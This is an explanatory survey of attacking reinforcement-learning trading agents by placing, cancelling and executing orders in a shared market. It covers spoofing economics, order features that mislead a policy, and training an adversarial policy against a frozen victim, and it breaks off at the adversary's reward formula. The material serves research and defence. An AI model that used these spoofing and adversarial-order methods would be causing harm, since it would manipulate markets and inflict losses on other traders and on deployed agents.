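# Attacking reinforcement-learning trading agents by trading in the same market

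## Learned trading agents, the order book and what an outsider can reach

A learned trading agent is a program that decides when to buy and sell by a rule it acquired through trial and error. The usual method is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes in a description of the market, picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that rewarding actions become more likely. The description consists mostly of prices and of orders waiting on an exchange, and other traders produce both. Someone who wants the agent to make a bad trade can therefore change its input by placing orders in the same market, without breaking into its computer.

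### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets match buyers with sellers through a limit order book, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). The book is the exchange's list of waiting buy orders (bids) and sell orders (asks), with their prices and sizes. A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody on the other side meets that price. The sender can cancel a waiting order until it trades. A market order trades at once at the best price on offer.

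The top three levels of an example book from Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, look like this:

| Bid size | Bid price | Ask price | Ask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | $585.33 | $585.94 | 200 |
| 18 | $585.32 | $585.98 | 200 |
| 150 | $585.10 | $586.10 | 200 |

The best bid is $585.33 and the best ask is $585.94. The 61-cent gap between them is the spread. Many programs treat the midpoint, $585.635, as "the price". Depth is the number of shares waiting at a given price, here 18 at the best bid and 200 at the best ask. The exchange fills better-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, older ones first.

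If a trader now sends a market order to buy 300 shares, it takes all 200 shares at $585.94 and another 100 at $585.98, for a total of more than $175,000. The best ask becomes $585.98 and the midpoint rises by two cents. Suppose the trader instead sends a limit order to buy 10 shares at $585.50. Nobody is selling at that price, so the order waits as the new best bid. The midpoint rises by eight and a half cents, to $585.72, without a trade. Cancelling the order restores the book, provided nobody sells to it first. Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own orders cause, and in a thin book a tiny order can have a greater impact than a large one.

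Traders also compare the two sides of the book using order-book imbalance, which is bid size minus ask size, divided by their sum. At the best prices above, it is (18 − 200) / (18 + 200), or about −0.83, meaning that sell orders far outweigh buy orders. Imbalance has some predictive value because more volume on the bid side makes a rise in the midpoint more likely, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) explains. This gives people a motive to spoof, which means displaying orders they intend to cancel, to give a false picture of supply or demand.

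A high cancellation rate does not identify a spoofer, because nearly all traders cancel often. *Fill Probabilities in a Limit Order Book with State-Dependent Stochastic Order Flows* (2024) found that traders cancelled at least 99.87% of limit orders in each of four sampled weeks. *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) cites a Nasdaq cancellation rate that was already about 95% in 2010. At that time, orders placed inside the spread typically disappeared within a fifth of a second, while market orders arrived about seven seconds apart.

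### The agent as a decision process

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. The market then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's policy, here a neural network, maps states to actions.

A much-used version comes from Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading*, a design that first appeared in 2020. The agent trades 30 stocks, and for each it can buy, hold or sell some number of shares. Its reward is the change in the value of its portfolio, less trading costs:

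r = (b′ + p′·h′) − (b + p·h) − c

Here b is cash, p the list of prices, h the list of shares held and c the cost of trading, which Yang and colleagues set at 0.1% of each trade's value. Primes mark the next step. The state is a list of 181 numbers, 31 for cash and holdings and 150 for closing prices and technical indicators. These indicators are summary statistics of recent prices, such as the relative strength index, which measures how far a price has recently moved.

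Agents that trade within the day tend to take the order book itself as input. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023), the attacked agents received 45 numbers: their cash, their shares, the ten best bids and ten best asks with the size at each, and three indicators. Other traders' orders can, in principle, alter all of these except the agent's own cash and shares. Some agents are less exposed because they also use company accounts and macroeconomic figures, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), and an attacker can't change those by placing orders.

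Other traders can also influence the agent's reward. *ABIDES-Gym* (Amrouni, Moulin and colleagues, 2021) presents a small training environment in which an agent wakes once a minute and buys 100 shares, sells 100 or does nothing. Its state holds its own position, the imbalance over the top three levels (as the bids' share of the total), the spread, the gap between the midpoint and the last trade, and the three latest changes in the midpoint. The reward is the change in cash plus holdings, valued at the last trade price. Suppose the agent starts with no shares and buys 100 at $585.94 from the book above. If another trader then sells a single share at the best bid of $585.33 before the agent's next step, the agent's reward is −$61, because that sale sets the price at which all 100 shares are valued.

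Most current agents learn by an actor-critic method, which trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy, and it assigns a probability to each action. The critic estimates V(s), the total future reward to expect from state s. After each step the training program calculates the advantage,

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s′ is the new state and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. A positive advantage means the action turned out better than the critic expected, so training raises that action's probability; a negative one lowers it. Nothing in the calculation concerns the sincerity of the orders in the book. If large bids usually came before price rises in training, the policy will tend to buy when it meets large bids, whoever placed them and why.

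The basic design of these agents has changed little. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* (2026) benchmarked five actor-critic algorithms on 20 large American stocks, testing each with a single round of training and with retraining as the test period advanced. According to *GIFT* (2026), most work still uses prices, volumes and indicators as fixed inputs, with a fixed reward that is either a short-horizon return or a hand-designed penalty for risk.

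### What the attacker knows

Security researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box covers everything in between, so the label means little without a list of what the attacker knows.

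In Ataiefard and Hemmati's attack, the attacker sees the state of the market and the victim's action in that state, which they describe as public on many trading platforms. The attacker does not see the victim's code, network architecture, weights or training algorithm. During training, however, the adversary (the attacking trader, itself a learned policy) also received the victim's profit from each action, and its reward included the change in the probability that the victim's network gave to the victim's chosen action. The experiment is therefore gray-box with respect to the victim's construction but closer to white-box with respect to its output. An ordinary exchange member can see orders and trades but not the probabilities inside a competitor's network.

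### Three routes to the agent's decisions

One way to mislead a trading agent is to alter its data feed. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) considers three attackers: an intruder on the connection between a broker and a trading program, a dishonest broker, and an intruder who has compromised an honest broker's systems. Each adds a small disturbance, calculated in advance, to the stream of prices the program receives, while actual market prices stay the same. These attacks all require a break-in or an accomplice. Ataiefard and Hemmati regard such access as almost infeasible because exchanges guard their systems well, but Nehemya and colleagues suggest that with so much money at stake, even a broker may not deserve trust.

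Anyone with a social media account can plant false text, but it works directly only on agents that read text, today mostly those built on large language models. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) can only post, and the study explicitly excludes spoofing and other order-based attacks.

The remaining route, and the subject here, is trading. An attack through market participation uses only orders, cancellations and trades that any market member could make. Unlike a corrupted feed, it gives the victim genuine data. The misleading bid is really in the book, where every other participant sees it too, so the victim would learn nothing by checking its feed against a second supplier. The attacker needs capital, and any displayed order may trade before its owner can cancel it. Other traders may also respond in ways that spoil the plan.

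### Harm and profit

An attacker may want to make the victim lose money or to make money itself, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Other traders are in the market too, so the victim's losses may go to one of them, and the attacker's gains may come from one of them. To show harm, an experimenter has to run the same market with and without the attacker and compare the victim's results. Showing profit requires tracking the attacker's own account, after fees and after it has sold its remaining holdings.

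Ataiefard and Hemmati found that their adversary harmed its victims but also lost money itself in all nine combinations of victim and market they tested. It always lost a smaller share than its victim did. Such an attack makes sense only for someone with a reason beyond trading profit to hurt the victim, such as a business rival.

*When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025) studies the opposite case. The researchers trained a market maker, a trader that keeps both bids and asks in the book and earns the spread, in a simulated market where another program was executing a large order in equal slices at regular intervals. The market maker learned to profit from the price drift that the slices caused. The researchers helped it considerably by telling it whether the program was present and whether it was buying or selling. Even so, they did not find that the market maker's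 higher profits necessarily made the other program's trading significantly more expensive. A profit-seeking agent also need not target a particular trader. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) starts from the concern that an agent whose only goal is reward may learn to manipulate prices because doing so is profitable.

Many studies count how often an attack changes the victim's decision, without measuring the victim's losses or the attacker's profit. Wang and Saxena defend this practice by arguing that any change is worth something to an attacker who trades ahead of it. That holds if the attacker can predict the change and the resulting price move covers the costs, and both conditions need testing. The count is also a poor guide to the victim's losses. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked trading systems made of several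 language models and calculated how each changed decision affected a $100,000 portfolio. Their most effective attack, which overrode the component that makes the final decision, flipped 97.2% of decisions, but the median successful flip changed the portfolio's final value by $0.

### Why the experiments use a simulated market

Most trading strategies are first tested on historical prices. Yang and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that their agent's trades do not affect the market. That assumption excludes the effect that a study of order-based attacks needs to measure. In a replay, a victim could still respond to a planted bid, but no one else could, because every other recorded order arrives as it originally did. Balch and colleagues measured the difference by sending large market orders into a replay of an hour of real orders and into a simulation whose traders could react. In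 the replay, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. In the simulation, it settled at a new level.

The simulated traders in that comparison ran on ABIDES, the open-source simulator used in much of the later work. *ABIDES* (Byrd, Hybinette and Balch, 2019) describes a program in which up to tens of thousands of software traders send messages to a simulated exchange, in a format modelled on Nasdaq's. The traders follow simple rules. Value traders receive noisy readings of an outside "fundamental" value and buy when the price is below their estimate of it. Momentum traders fit a line to recent trade prices and bet that the trend will continue. Noise traders place more or less random orders, and some set-ups add a market maker. An experimenter can run the same day twice from the same random seed, with and without one trader's orders, and attribute any difference to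 those orders. This is impossible on a real exchange because, as Byrd and colleagues point out, one cannot both place and not place an order for a million IBM shares at ten o'clock on a given morning. The simulator's main weakness is that its results depend on the mix of traders the experimenter chooses. Value traders pull the price back towards a fundamental value that no order can change, so the number of them helps determine how long a false signal lasts. Balch and colleagues did not settle whether replay or simulation comes closer to a real market.

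## How an outsider's orders change what the agent sees

An outsider can change a trading agent's input in three ways. Displaying orders alters the sizes in the order book. Trading moves prices and every indicator calculated from them. Taking the other side of the agent's trades changes its cash and holdings. The agents that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked were exposed to all three, because their input included the order book, price indicators and their own account.

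### Displayed orders and book features

Take a small book with two price levels on each side:

| Bid size | Bid price | Ask price | Ask size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $100.00 | $100.01 | 300 |
| 500 | $99.99 | $100.02 | 500 |

Agents that receive summary features instead of the book itself often get its imbalance, (B − A) / (B + A), where B and A are the total bid and ask sizes over however many levels the designer chooses. Another feature is the size-weighted average price, the input to the price predictors that Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked. It averages every listed price, bid or ask, weighting each by the number of shares waiting there:

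SWA = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

Now suppose an attacker adds a bid for 800 shares at $99.99. Separately, starting again from the original book, suppose the attacker sends a market order to buy 300 shares. The features change as follows:

| | Midpoint | Imbalance, best level | Imbalance, both levels | Size-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original book | $100.005 | 0 | 0 | $100.005 |
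| 800-share bid added at $99.99 | $100.005 | 0 | 0.33 | $100.000 |
| 300-share market buy | $100.010 | −0.25 | 0.23 | $100.004 |

The added bid raises the two-level imbalance from 0 to 0.33, which most traders would take as a sign of buying pressure. But it also lowers the size-weighted average by half a cent, because it puts more weight on a price below the average. An agent that uses only the best level sees no change. The market buy is just as ambiguous because it raises the midpoint, lowers the size-weighted average, and moves the two imbalance measures in opposite directions.

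So an attacker who wants the victim to buy can't rely on displaying a large bid. The effect depends on which features the victim uses, what the policy learned to associate with them, how many levels they cover, and how they weight those levels. The simulated traders in *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders*, for example, give exponentially less weight to deeper levels. If the second level counted half as much as the first, the added bid would lift imbalance to 0.27 instead of 0.33.

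A displayed order also affects the victim directly only if it is in the book when the victim reads it. Ataiefard and Hemmati's agents read the book every 20 milliseconds, so almost any order would show up. An agent that reads the book once a minute would miss an order that appeared and disappeared between readings, although it might still see the effects if other traders had reacted to the order.

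### Trades and price indicators

Cancelling a displayed order removes it from the book, but a trade stays in the price history. That history feeds the three indicators in Ataiefard and Hemmati's set-up:

- The relative strength index (RSI) compares recent price rises with recent falls, on a scale from 0 to 100.
- The commodity channel index (CCI) measures how far the price is from its recent average, relative to its usual deviation from that average.
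- Moving average convergence/divergence (MACD) is the difference between a short-run and a long-run moving average of the price.

In its simplest form, RSI is 100 × U / (U + D), where U is the sum of the price rises over a window and D is the sum of the falls. If U and D are both two cents, RSI is 50. The half-cent rise from the 300-share purchase takes it to about 56, assuming that no other price change enters or leaves the window. MACD moves much less at first. With the customary 12-step and 26-step averages, the same rise adds only about 0.04 cents at the next step, because both averages still consist mostly of older prices. An attacker has to hold the price away from its old level for a while to shift MACD noticeably.

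The length of a step also matters. An RSI over 14 readings taken 20 milliseconds apart stops reflecting a trade after about 0.3 seconds. An agent that uses daily closing prices sees only the price at the close.

Real markets also respond to trades with a delay. Using data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that a market order smaller than the queue at the best opposite price does not move the price immediately, but the price tends to drift in the order's direction afterwards. Once the market has traded the same quantity again, the average impact is roughly proportional to the square root of the order's size.

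A similar rule holds for large orders that traders split into many small ones. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, give it as

impact = σ · Y · (Q / V)^β, with β ≈ 0.5,

where σ is the stock's daily volatility, Q the size of the whole order, V the day's trading volume and Y a constant of about 0.5. For a stock with 2% daily volatility, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1%. Doubling the effect takes four times as many shares. If the stock trades $500 million a day, the first tenth of a percent requires $5 million of purchases. The effect also fades once the buying stops, to about two-thirds of its peak after one or two times the duration of the order and to about half after ten.

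### The agent's own account and its later training

An outsider can change the victim's holdings and cash only by trading with it. If the victim keeps a bid in the book and the attacker sells to it, the victim ends up with more shares and less cash without having made a new decision. This changes its next input and may change its next action, because a policy that would buy when it holds nothing may well sell when it holds a lot. If the victim uses market orders instead, the attacker can display an order for it to trade against. Both methods require the victim to be willing to trade, so they give the attacker less freedom than changing the victim's input just by displaying orders.

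An outsider's orders can also affect an agent in a fourth, slower way, through retraining. An agent that periodically updates its policy on recent data, as some of those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equity Trading* did, will learn from any prices in that data that an attacker has distorted. Ataiefard and Hemmati did not test this effect, because they trained their victims first and then set the adversary against the saved policies.

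### What the orders cost

The 800-share bid in the example commits $79,992 of capital, since the attacker must be able to pay if someone sells. If nobody does, the attacker cancels the bid and has spent nothing. The market buy needs only $30,003 but spends it at once. Selling the 300 shares back at the best bid returns $30,000, for a loss of $3 before fees. That sale also uses up the bids at $100.00 and returns the midpoint to $100.005, undoing the effect. This is a round trip, a sequence of trades that starts and ends with no shares held. Whether a round trip can cover its cost depends on how other traders respond before it ends.

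Goldblum and colleagues make the same distinction between capital and cost. Their effective attacks required roughly $5,000 to $54,000 of capital on average, depending on the stock and the predictor, but cost less than $1 on average. They attribute the low cost to trades being rare within their one-minute windows and to prices rising about as much as they fell. They also left out fees and replayed recorded data, so other traders could not react.

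In a live market, orders tend to fill at bad times for their owner. Albers, Cucuringu and colleagues (2025), in *To Make, or to Take, That Is the Question*, placed 232,897 minimum-size orders at the best bid or ask for Binance's main bitcoin contract over one week, cancelling an order only when the price had moved away from it. When the queues at the best bid and ask were about equally long, roughly half of the orders filled, and the price then tended to move against their owner. This is partly mechanical, because the price can't fall through a bid without filling it, but it may rise and leave the bid unfilled.

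Quick cancellation reduces the risk a great deal. Albers and colleagues contrast their 50% with an estimate of less than 2%, under similar conditions, for orders that other traders could cancel at any time. The queue also gives an attacker some protection. In the example, sellers would have to fill the bids for 300 shares at $100.00 and the older bids for 500 at $99.99 before reaching the planted bid. But a seller large enough to do that is also the most likely to push the price down further, leaving the attacker with 800 shares bought at too high a price.

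### How far displayed orders move prices

So far the planted bid has changed the victim's input only by being in the book. If other traders react to it, the price may also move, and the indicators with it, without any trade by the attacker.

On average, displayed orders go together with price moves. In evidence that Gould and colleagues review, a market order had about four times the price impact of a limit order of the same size. Limit orders at or behind the best price had no immediate impact but a significant lasting one. Orders one or two price steps behind the best moved the price only about 20% less than orders at the best.

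Cont, Kukanov and Stoikov (2010), in *The Price Impact of Order Book Events*, put limit orders, cancellations and trades on a common scale. Their measure, order flow imbalance (OFI), adds up everything that happens at the best prices during a short interval. New bids, cancelled asks and market buys count as positive, and their opposites as negative. In a simplified book with D shares at each price, the midpoint should move by

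ΔP = OFI / (2D)

ticks, a tick being the smallest price step, here one cent. With D set to 300, the 300-share market buy gives half a tick, as in the worked example. In data on 50 American stocks from April 2010, OFI over ten-second intervals explained 65% of the variation in price changes on average. Part of that fit is built in, since OFI includes the events that change the best price. When the researchers removed those events for some of the stocks, the figure fell to between 35% and 60%. Prices also moved less, for a given OFI, when the book was deeper.

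Under the formula, a spoofer who displays 800 shares at the best bid adds 800 to OFI, and cancelling them subtracts 800, so the two actions have no net effect on it. Any gain for the spoofer has to come from what others do while the order is visible.

The planted bid at $99.99 does not enter this version of OFI, because it lies behind the best price. In *Optimal Execution with Passive Market Impact*, Barzykin, Boyce and colleagues (2026) found that for six Nasdaq stocks, the chance of a fill fell much faster than the price response as orders were placed further from the midpoint. By their estimates for Tesla, moving an order five ticks further out leaves about 6% of its fill rate but 90% of the price response. That is close to ideal for a trader who wants an order to be seen but not filled. The trade-off was less favourable in currencies. For the pound against the dollar, the same move leaves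 about 9% of the fill rate and 26% of the price response.

These are associations, however. Traders often display large bids because they expect the price to rise, in which case it would have risen anyway. Running paired simulations with and without the order can isolate its effect, though the result again depends on the mix of traders. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* describes 10,000 runs for each of several order sizes. Larger sell orders displayed at the best ask lowered the midpoint more. The largest, equal to about 60% of the volume that normally traded over the run, had a much greater effect when the market included traders who respond to imbalance, because they began selling too. By contrast, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that displayed orders in ABIDES moved the midpoint, but larger orders did not move it more.

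Simulators that learn from recorded orders can get price impact badly wrong. In *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments*, Coletta, Jerome and colleagues (2023) tested a simulator in which a neural network generates each new order from the recent state of the market. Limit orders moved the simulated price more than market orders did, the reverse of what Gould and colleagues report, and trading strategies could make unrealistic profits by exploiting the network's input features. Nigmatulin and colleagues tested five newer generators on five stocks and found that impact grew faster with order size than the square-root rule implies and did not fade once the trading stopped. An attack tested in such a simulator could easily look stronger and longer-lasting than it would be on an exchange.

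In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) found that 31% of large orders could spoof the market, using data from a single cryptocurrency exchange, Coinbase. They trained a small neural network on a million orders from December 2022 to predict how the midpoint would move over the next second, given the size, distance and timing of recent orders. In its predictions, larger orders had more effect and distant ones less, and bitcoin orders affected the price of ether more clearly than ether orders affected the price of bitcoin. An attacker might therefore mislead an agent by trading in a market that the agent watches but does not trade in.

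They then considered a trader who wants to sell $100 worth of the asset at the best ask within one second, and who displays a large bid to attract buyers. If the small order has not filled by then, the trader must sell at the market and pay a fee of 0.05%. If the large bid has filled, the trader must sell off what it bought. The expected gain from spoofing is

expected cost without the large bid − expected cost with it.

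Fabre and Challet calculated this gain for 88.3 million orders from four days in December 2024, treating each as the large displayed order. The gain was positive for 7% of all orders and for 31% of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500.

This count covers orders that would have been useful to a spoofer according to the model, whether or not anyone placed them to deceive. It includes any order with a gain above zero, and the gains must have been tiny, since the fee at stake was five cents. In the second after a flagged large order, the price moved in the order's direction by an average of 0.15 basis points (hundredths of a percent), compared with 0.05 for other large orders. On a coin priced at $100,000, those moves are $1.50 and 50 cents. The flagged orders were also further from the best price, which Fabre and Challet take as a sign of how spoofers behave. But their formula penalises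 the risk of a fill, so it would tend to pick out distant orders regardless of who placed them.

### From a changed input to a loss

Even a large change in the input may leave the victim's action unchanged. Suppose a policy assigns probabilities of 60% to holding, 30% to buying and 10% to selling, and a planted bid shifts these to 52%, 40% and 8%. An agent that always takes the most probable action still holds. To change the action, the attacker has to push the input across a boundary where a different action becomes the most probable, and most arbitrary changes don't move the input toward such a boundary.

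Goldblum and colleagues added random orders worth more than $2 million to the recorded order book to test how arbitrary changes affected their predictors. The predictors chose among three outcomes and were right only 34% to 37% of the time without these orders, so they had little accuracy to lose. Their accuracy changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, which the researchers generously interpreted as robustness to noise. The largest drop, for a neural network trained on Ford shares, was from 36.6% to 33.1%, no better than guessing. Orders that the researchers optimised against the predictors still did far more damage, with a small fraction of the capital.

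Changing the victim's action does not always make it lose money. If the planted bid persuades the victim to buy 100 shares at $100.01 and the best bid then rises to $100.05 on unrelated news, the attack has left the victim $4 better off before fees. Ataiefard and Hemmati make the related point that a victim that loses money on one altered trade may make up for it with its next few decisions.

An attacker can also cause a loss without changing the victim's action. If the victim plans to buy 300 shares and the attacker first buys the ones offered at $100.01, the victim pays $100.02 per share, or $3 more in total, for the same trade. Ataiefard and Hemmati found that only 10% to 18% of their victims' losses came from trading directly with the adversary. From this and the adversary's high rewards, they inferred that it worked mainly by creating out-of-distribution inputs, meaning order books unlike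 those in the victims' training. But the remaining losses could also include ordinary trades with third parties at prices that the adversary's trades had worsened.

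## Training an adversary by trading against a fixed agent

An attacker who wants to mislead a particular trading agent has to find the few orders that affect its decisions. With access to the victim's network, the attacker could calculate which changes to the input would alter the output. Without access, the attacker can train a second agent to find these orders by trial and error. The second agent acts in the same environment as the victim and receives a reward when the victim does badly. Researchers call the rule it learns an adversarial policy.

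Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated robots. They also considered markets, pointing out that a trader can place orders that show up in a competitor's data feed, but can't alter what the feed shows about anyone else's orders.

### The victim as part of the environment

Gleave and colleagues start from a two-player Markov game, a Markov decision process with two agents. In state s, the adversary takes action x and the victim takes action a. The next state is s′ with probability T(s′ | s, x, a), and each player receives its own reward. Learning to play such a game is hard because the best action depends on what the other player does, and the other player may also be learning.

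Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. A frozen victim no longer learns, and in state s it takes action a with a fixed probability π(a | s). The adversary then faces the transition probabilities

T′(s′ | s, x) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, x, a),

where the sum runs over all the actions open to the victim. The victim's choices have become one more source of chance in the environment. What remains is an ordinary decision process with a single agent, and the adversary looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, just as any other learning agent would.

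Suppose that displaying a certain bid makes the victim buy 70% of the time, that each purchase raises the price by one tick, and that nothing else moves the price. The adversary can then treat the victim as part of an environment in which displaying the bid raises the price with probability 0.7. It can learn this probability without modeling the victim's decisions. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also treats a fixed opponent as part of the environment, in games where one player's gain need not be the other's loss, a class that includes markets.

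The attacker doesn't know π, and so doesn't know T′ either, even if they know all of the exchange's rules. The adversary therefore has to learn by playing against the victim many times.

The victim's policy must also stay fixed while the adversary trains. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. If a trading agent's owner retrains it every month, its policy is fixed only between retrainings, and the new policy may react differently to an adversary that learned to exploit the old one.

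π must also depend only on the state. A trading agent's decisions depend on its own cash and holdings, which a competitor can't see. If the adversary's view of the state omits them, the victim will sometimes buy and sometimes sell given the same order book, seemingly at random. The adversary can still learn, but it learns an average over the victim's possible holdings.

### Evidence from simulated robots

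The victims in the original experiments played four two-player contests in a physics simulator. In one, called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block the runner. Other researchers had trained the victims against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million, less than 3% as many. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each contest, and the reward depended only on who had won. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

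The adversary won 86% of contests against the runner, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary fell to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance without being touched.

To find out whether the adversary's visible position was causing this, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing its reading of the opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The adversary's behaviour stayed the same. These are the opponent's win rates:

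| Opponent | Runner sees the opponent | Runner is masked |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | at most 1% |

Blinding the runner made it perform worse against a normal blocker but almost completely protected it against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning by influencing what the runner observed.

The same test would work in a simulated market. The experimenter would leave the adversary's orders on the exchange, where they could trade and move prices, but delete them from the copy of the order book that the victim reads. Any loss that remained would come from the orders' price impact, including other traders' reactions to them, while any loss that disappeared would have come from the victim reading the orders. Ataiefard and Hemmati could only infer how much each contributed from the small share of losses from direct trades with the adversary.

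To test whether any strange behaviour would have confused the runner, which had trained only against competent opponents, Gleave and colleagues paired the victims with an opponent that moved at random and another that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo contests, but 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. In most cases, then, unfamiliar input was not enough to beat the victim, and the adversary had learned something more specific. A trading experiment can include the same control, a trader who spends the adversary's budget on random orders.

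The researchers then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to around 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the improved runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had, using the different method of lying on the ground and tripping the runner up. The extra training removed one weakness but did not make the runner safe, although it forced the attacker to rely on physical contact.

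Gleave and colleagues also found that the attack worked much less well on four-legged robots, where the victim observed 15 numbers describing its opponent's joints, than on humanoids, where it observed 24. They suggested that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of its input. By that reasoning, the trading agents, which have 45 inputs, would be fairly vulnerable.

An agent with a small input can still be attacked. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained robots to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated person moved about on the other side of a road that neither could cross. The robots observed only about a dozen numbers, mostly positions, which fully described the situation. The person's position did not affect the task, but an adversary controlling the person could make a robot freeze halfway to the second box by loitering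 near a corner of the map. The adversary lowered average scores by up to 126%, to below zero.

During the original training, the person took random steps and so rarely went far. When Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a person who walked in longer straight lines and covered more of the map, the effect disappeared. This suggests that the variety of a victim's training matters at least as much as the size of its input. Lim and Soh could not say exactly why the change helped, because the new robots' networks still gave weight to the person's position.

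### The attack on a superhuman Go program

Robots that fall over when an opponent lies down may simply be poor players, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked a much stronger one in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Their target was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture.

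The adversary loses to human amateurs, which shows that Wang and colleagues had not merely trained a better Go program. A similar test in a market is to see whether an adversary that beats its victim also makes money when the victim isn't there. If it does, it may just be a good trader. KataGo's weakness was also simple enough for people to exploit. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

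### From a two-player game to a market

Both experiments involved two players, free moves and a clear winner. One player's win was the other's loss, so rewarding the adversary for winning was the same as rewarding it for harming its opponent. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues found that the original attack depends heavily on this zero-sum property, and they redesigned the adversary's objective so that it no longer relies on it. A market is not zero-sum between any two traders, so whoever trains the adversary has to decide whether to reward it for making a profit or for harming the other agent.

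The adversary must also influence its victim through a market that other participants affect. In the closest experiments outside finance, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attacked agents in a battle game and a driving simulator using "neutral" agents that took no part in the victims' task. The neutral agents could influence the victims only through their shared surroundings, and did not know the victims' rewards. Peng and colleagues instead rewarded them for visible signs of failure, such as damage to the victims or delays in their task, and reported reductions in the victims' win rates of 40% to 96%, depending on the scenario. Trading offers fewer such signs, since a trader holding a falling stock may still be following a profitable plan.

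Noise in the victim's results slows the adversary's learning. Suppose an attack costs the victim $10 a day on average, and the victim's daily results have a standard deviation of $200. The average over n days has a standard error of $200/√n, so a $10 effect takes 1,600 trading days, or more than six years, to reach two standard errors. A simulator can greatly shorten this by running the same day with and without the attack.

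Training in a live market is also expensive, because the adversary loses real money on its mistakes, while a simulated robot's falls cost only electricity. It is slow as well. Training for 20 million steps would take about 17 trading days against a victim that acts every 20 milliseconds, and about 200 years against one that acts once a minute. In practice, the attacker needs a simulator and a stand-in that behaves like the victim.

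Finally, a Go player knows which moves its opponent made, but a trader may see that somebody bought 100 shares without knowing that it was the victim. Exchanges differ in how much they reveal about who made each trade. An adversary that can't pick out the victim's actions can't learn how its own orders affect them.

### How Ataiefard and Hemmati trained theirs

Ataiefard and Hemmati avoided most of these problems by doing all the training inside ABIDES, with a victim whose actions the adversary could see. Their procedure runs as follows:

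1. Train the victim to trade, then freeze its policy.
2. Put the victim and the adversary into the same simulated market, along with the simulator's other traders.
3. Give the adversary the state of the market, the victim's action in that state and the victim's profit from it.
4. Let the adversary place an order, provided its remaining budget covers it.
5. Add the order to the book or execute it, which changes the book and perhaps the price.
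6. Run the victim's network on the new state, compare its output with the output before the order, and calculate the adversary's reward.

The last four steps repeat throughout training. The adversary's policy is a neural network with both convolutional and fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights to each group of neighbouring inputs, so it can detect a local pattern, such as a large order beside a small one, anywhere in the order book. A fully connected layer combines all of its inputs, so the network can combine these patterns with everything else it receives.

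They trained this network with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard actor-critic method. Gleave and colleagues had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a close relative that adds a limit on how far the policy can change in one update. Neither algorithm needs to calculate how the victim's output depends on its input.

The training data covered four days, or up to 4.7 million steps of 20 milliseconds if these were full sessions of six and a half hours. Consecutive order books are nearly identical, though, and four days include few changes in the market's general direction or volatility. An adversary trained on this data could easily learn a strategy that works only in similar conditions.

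### The reward formula

The adversary's reward for each step is

R = (Balance + P − P̂)·α + |π(a|S) − π(â|Ŝ)|.

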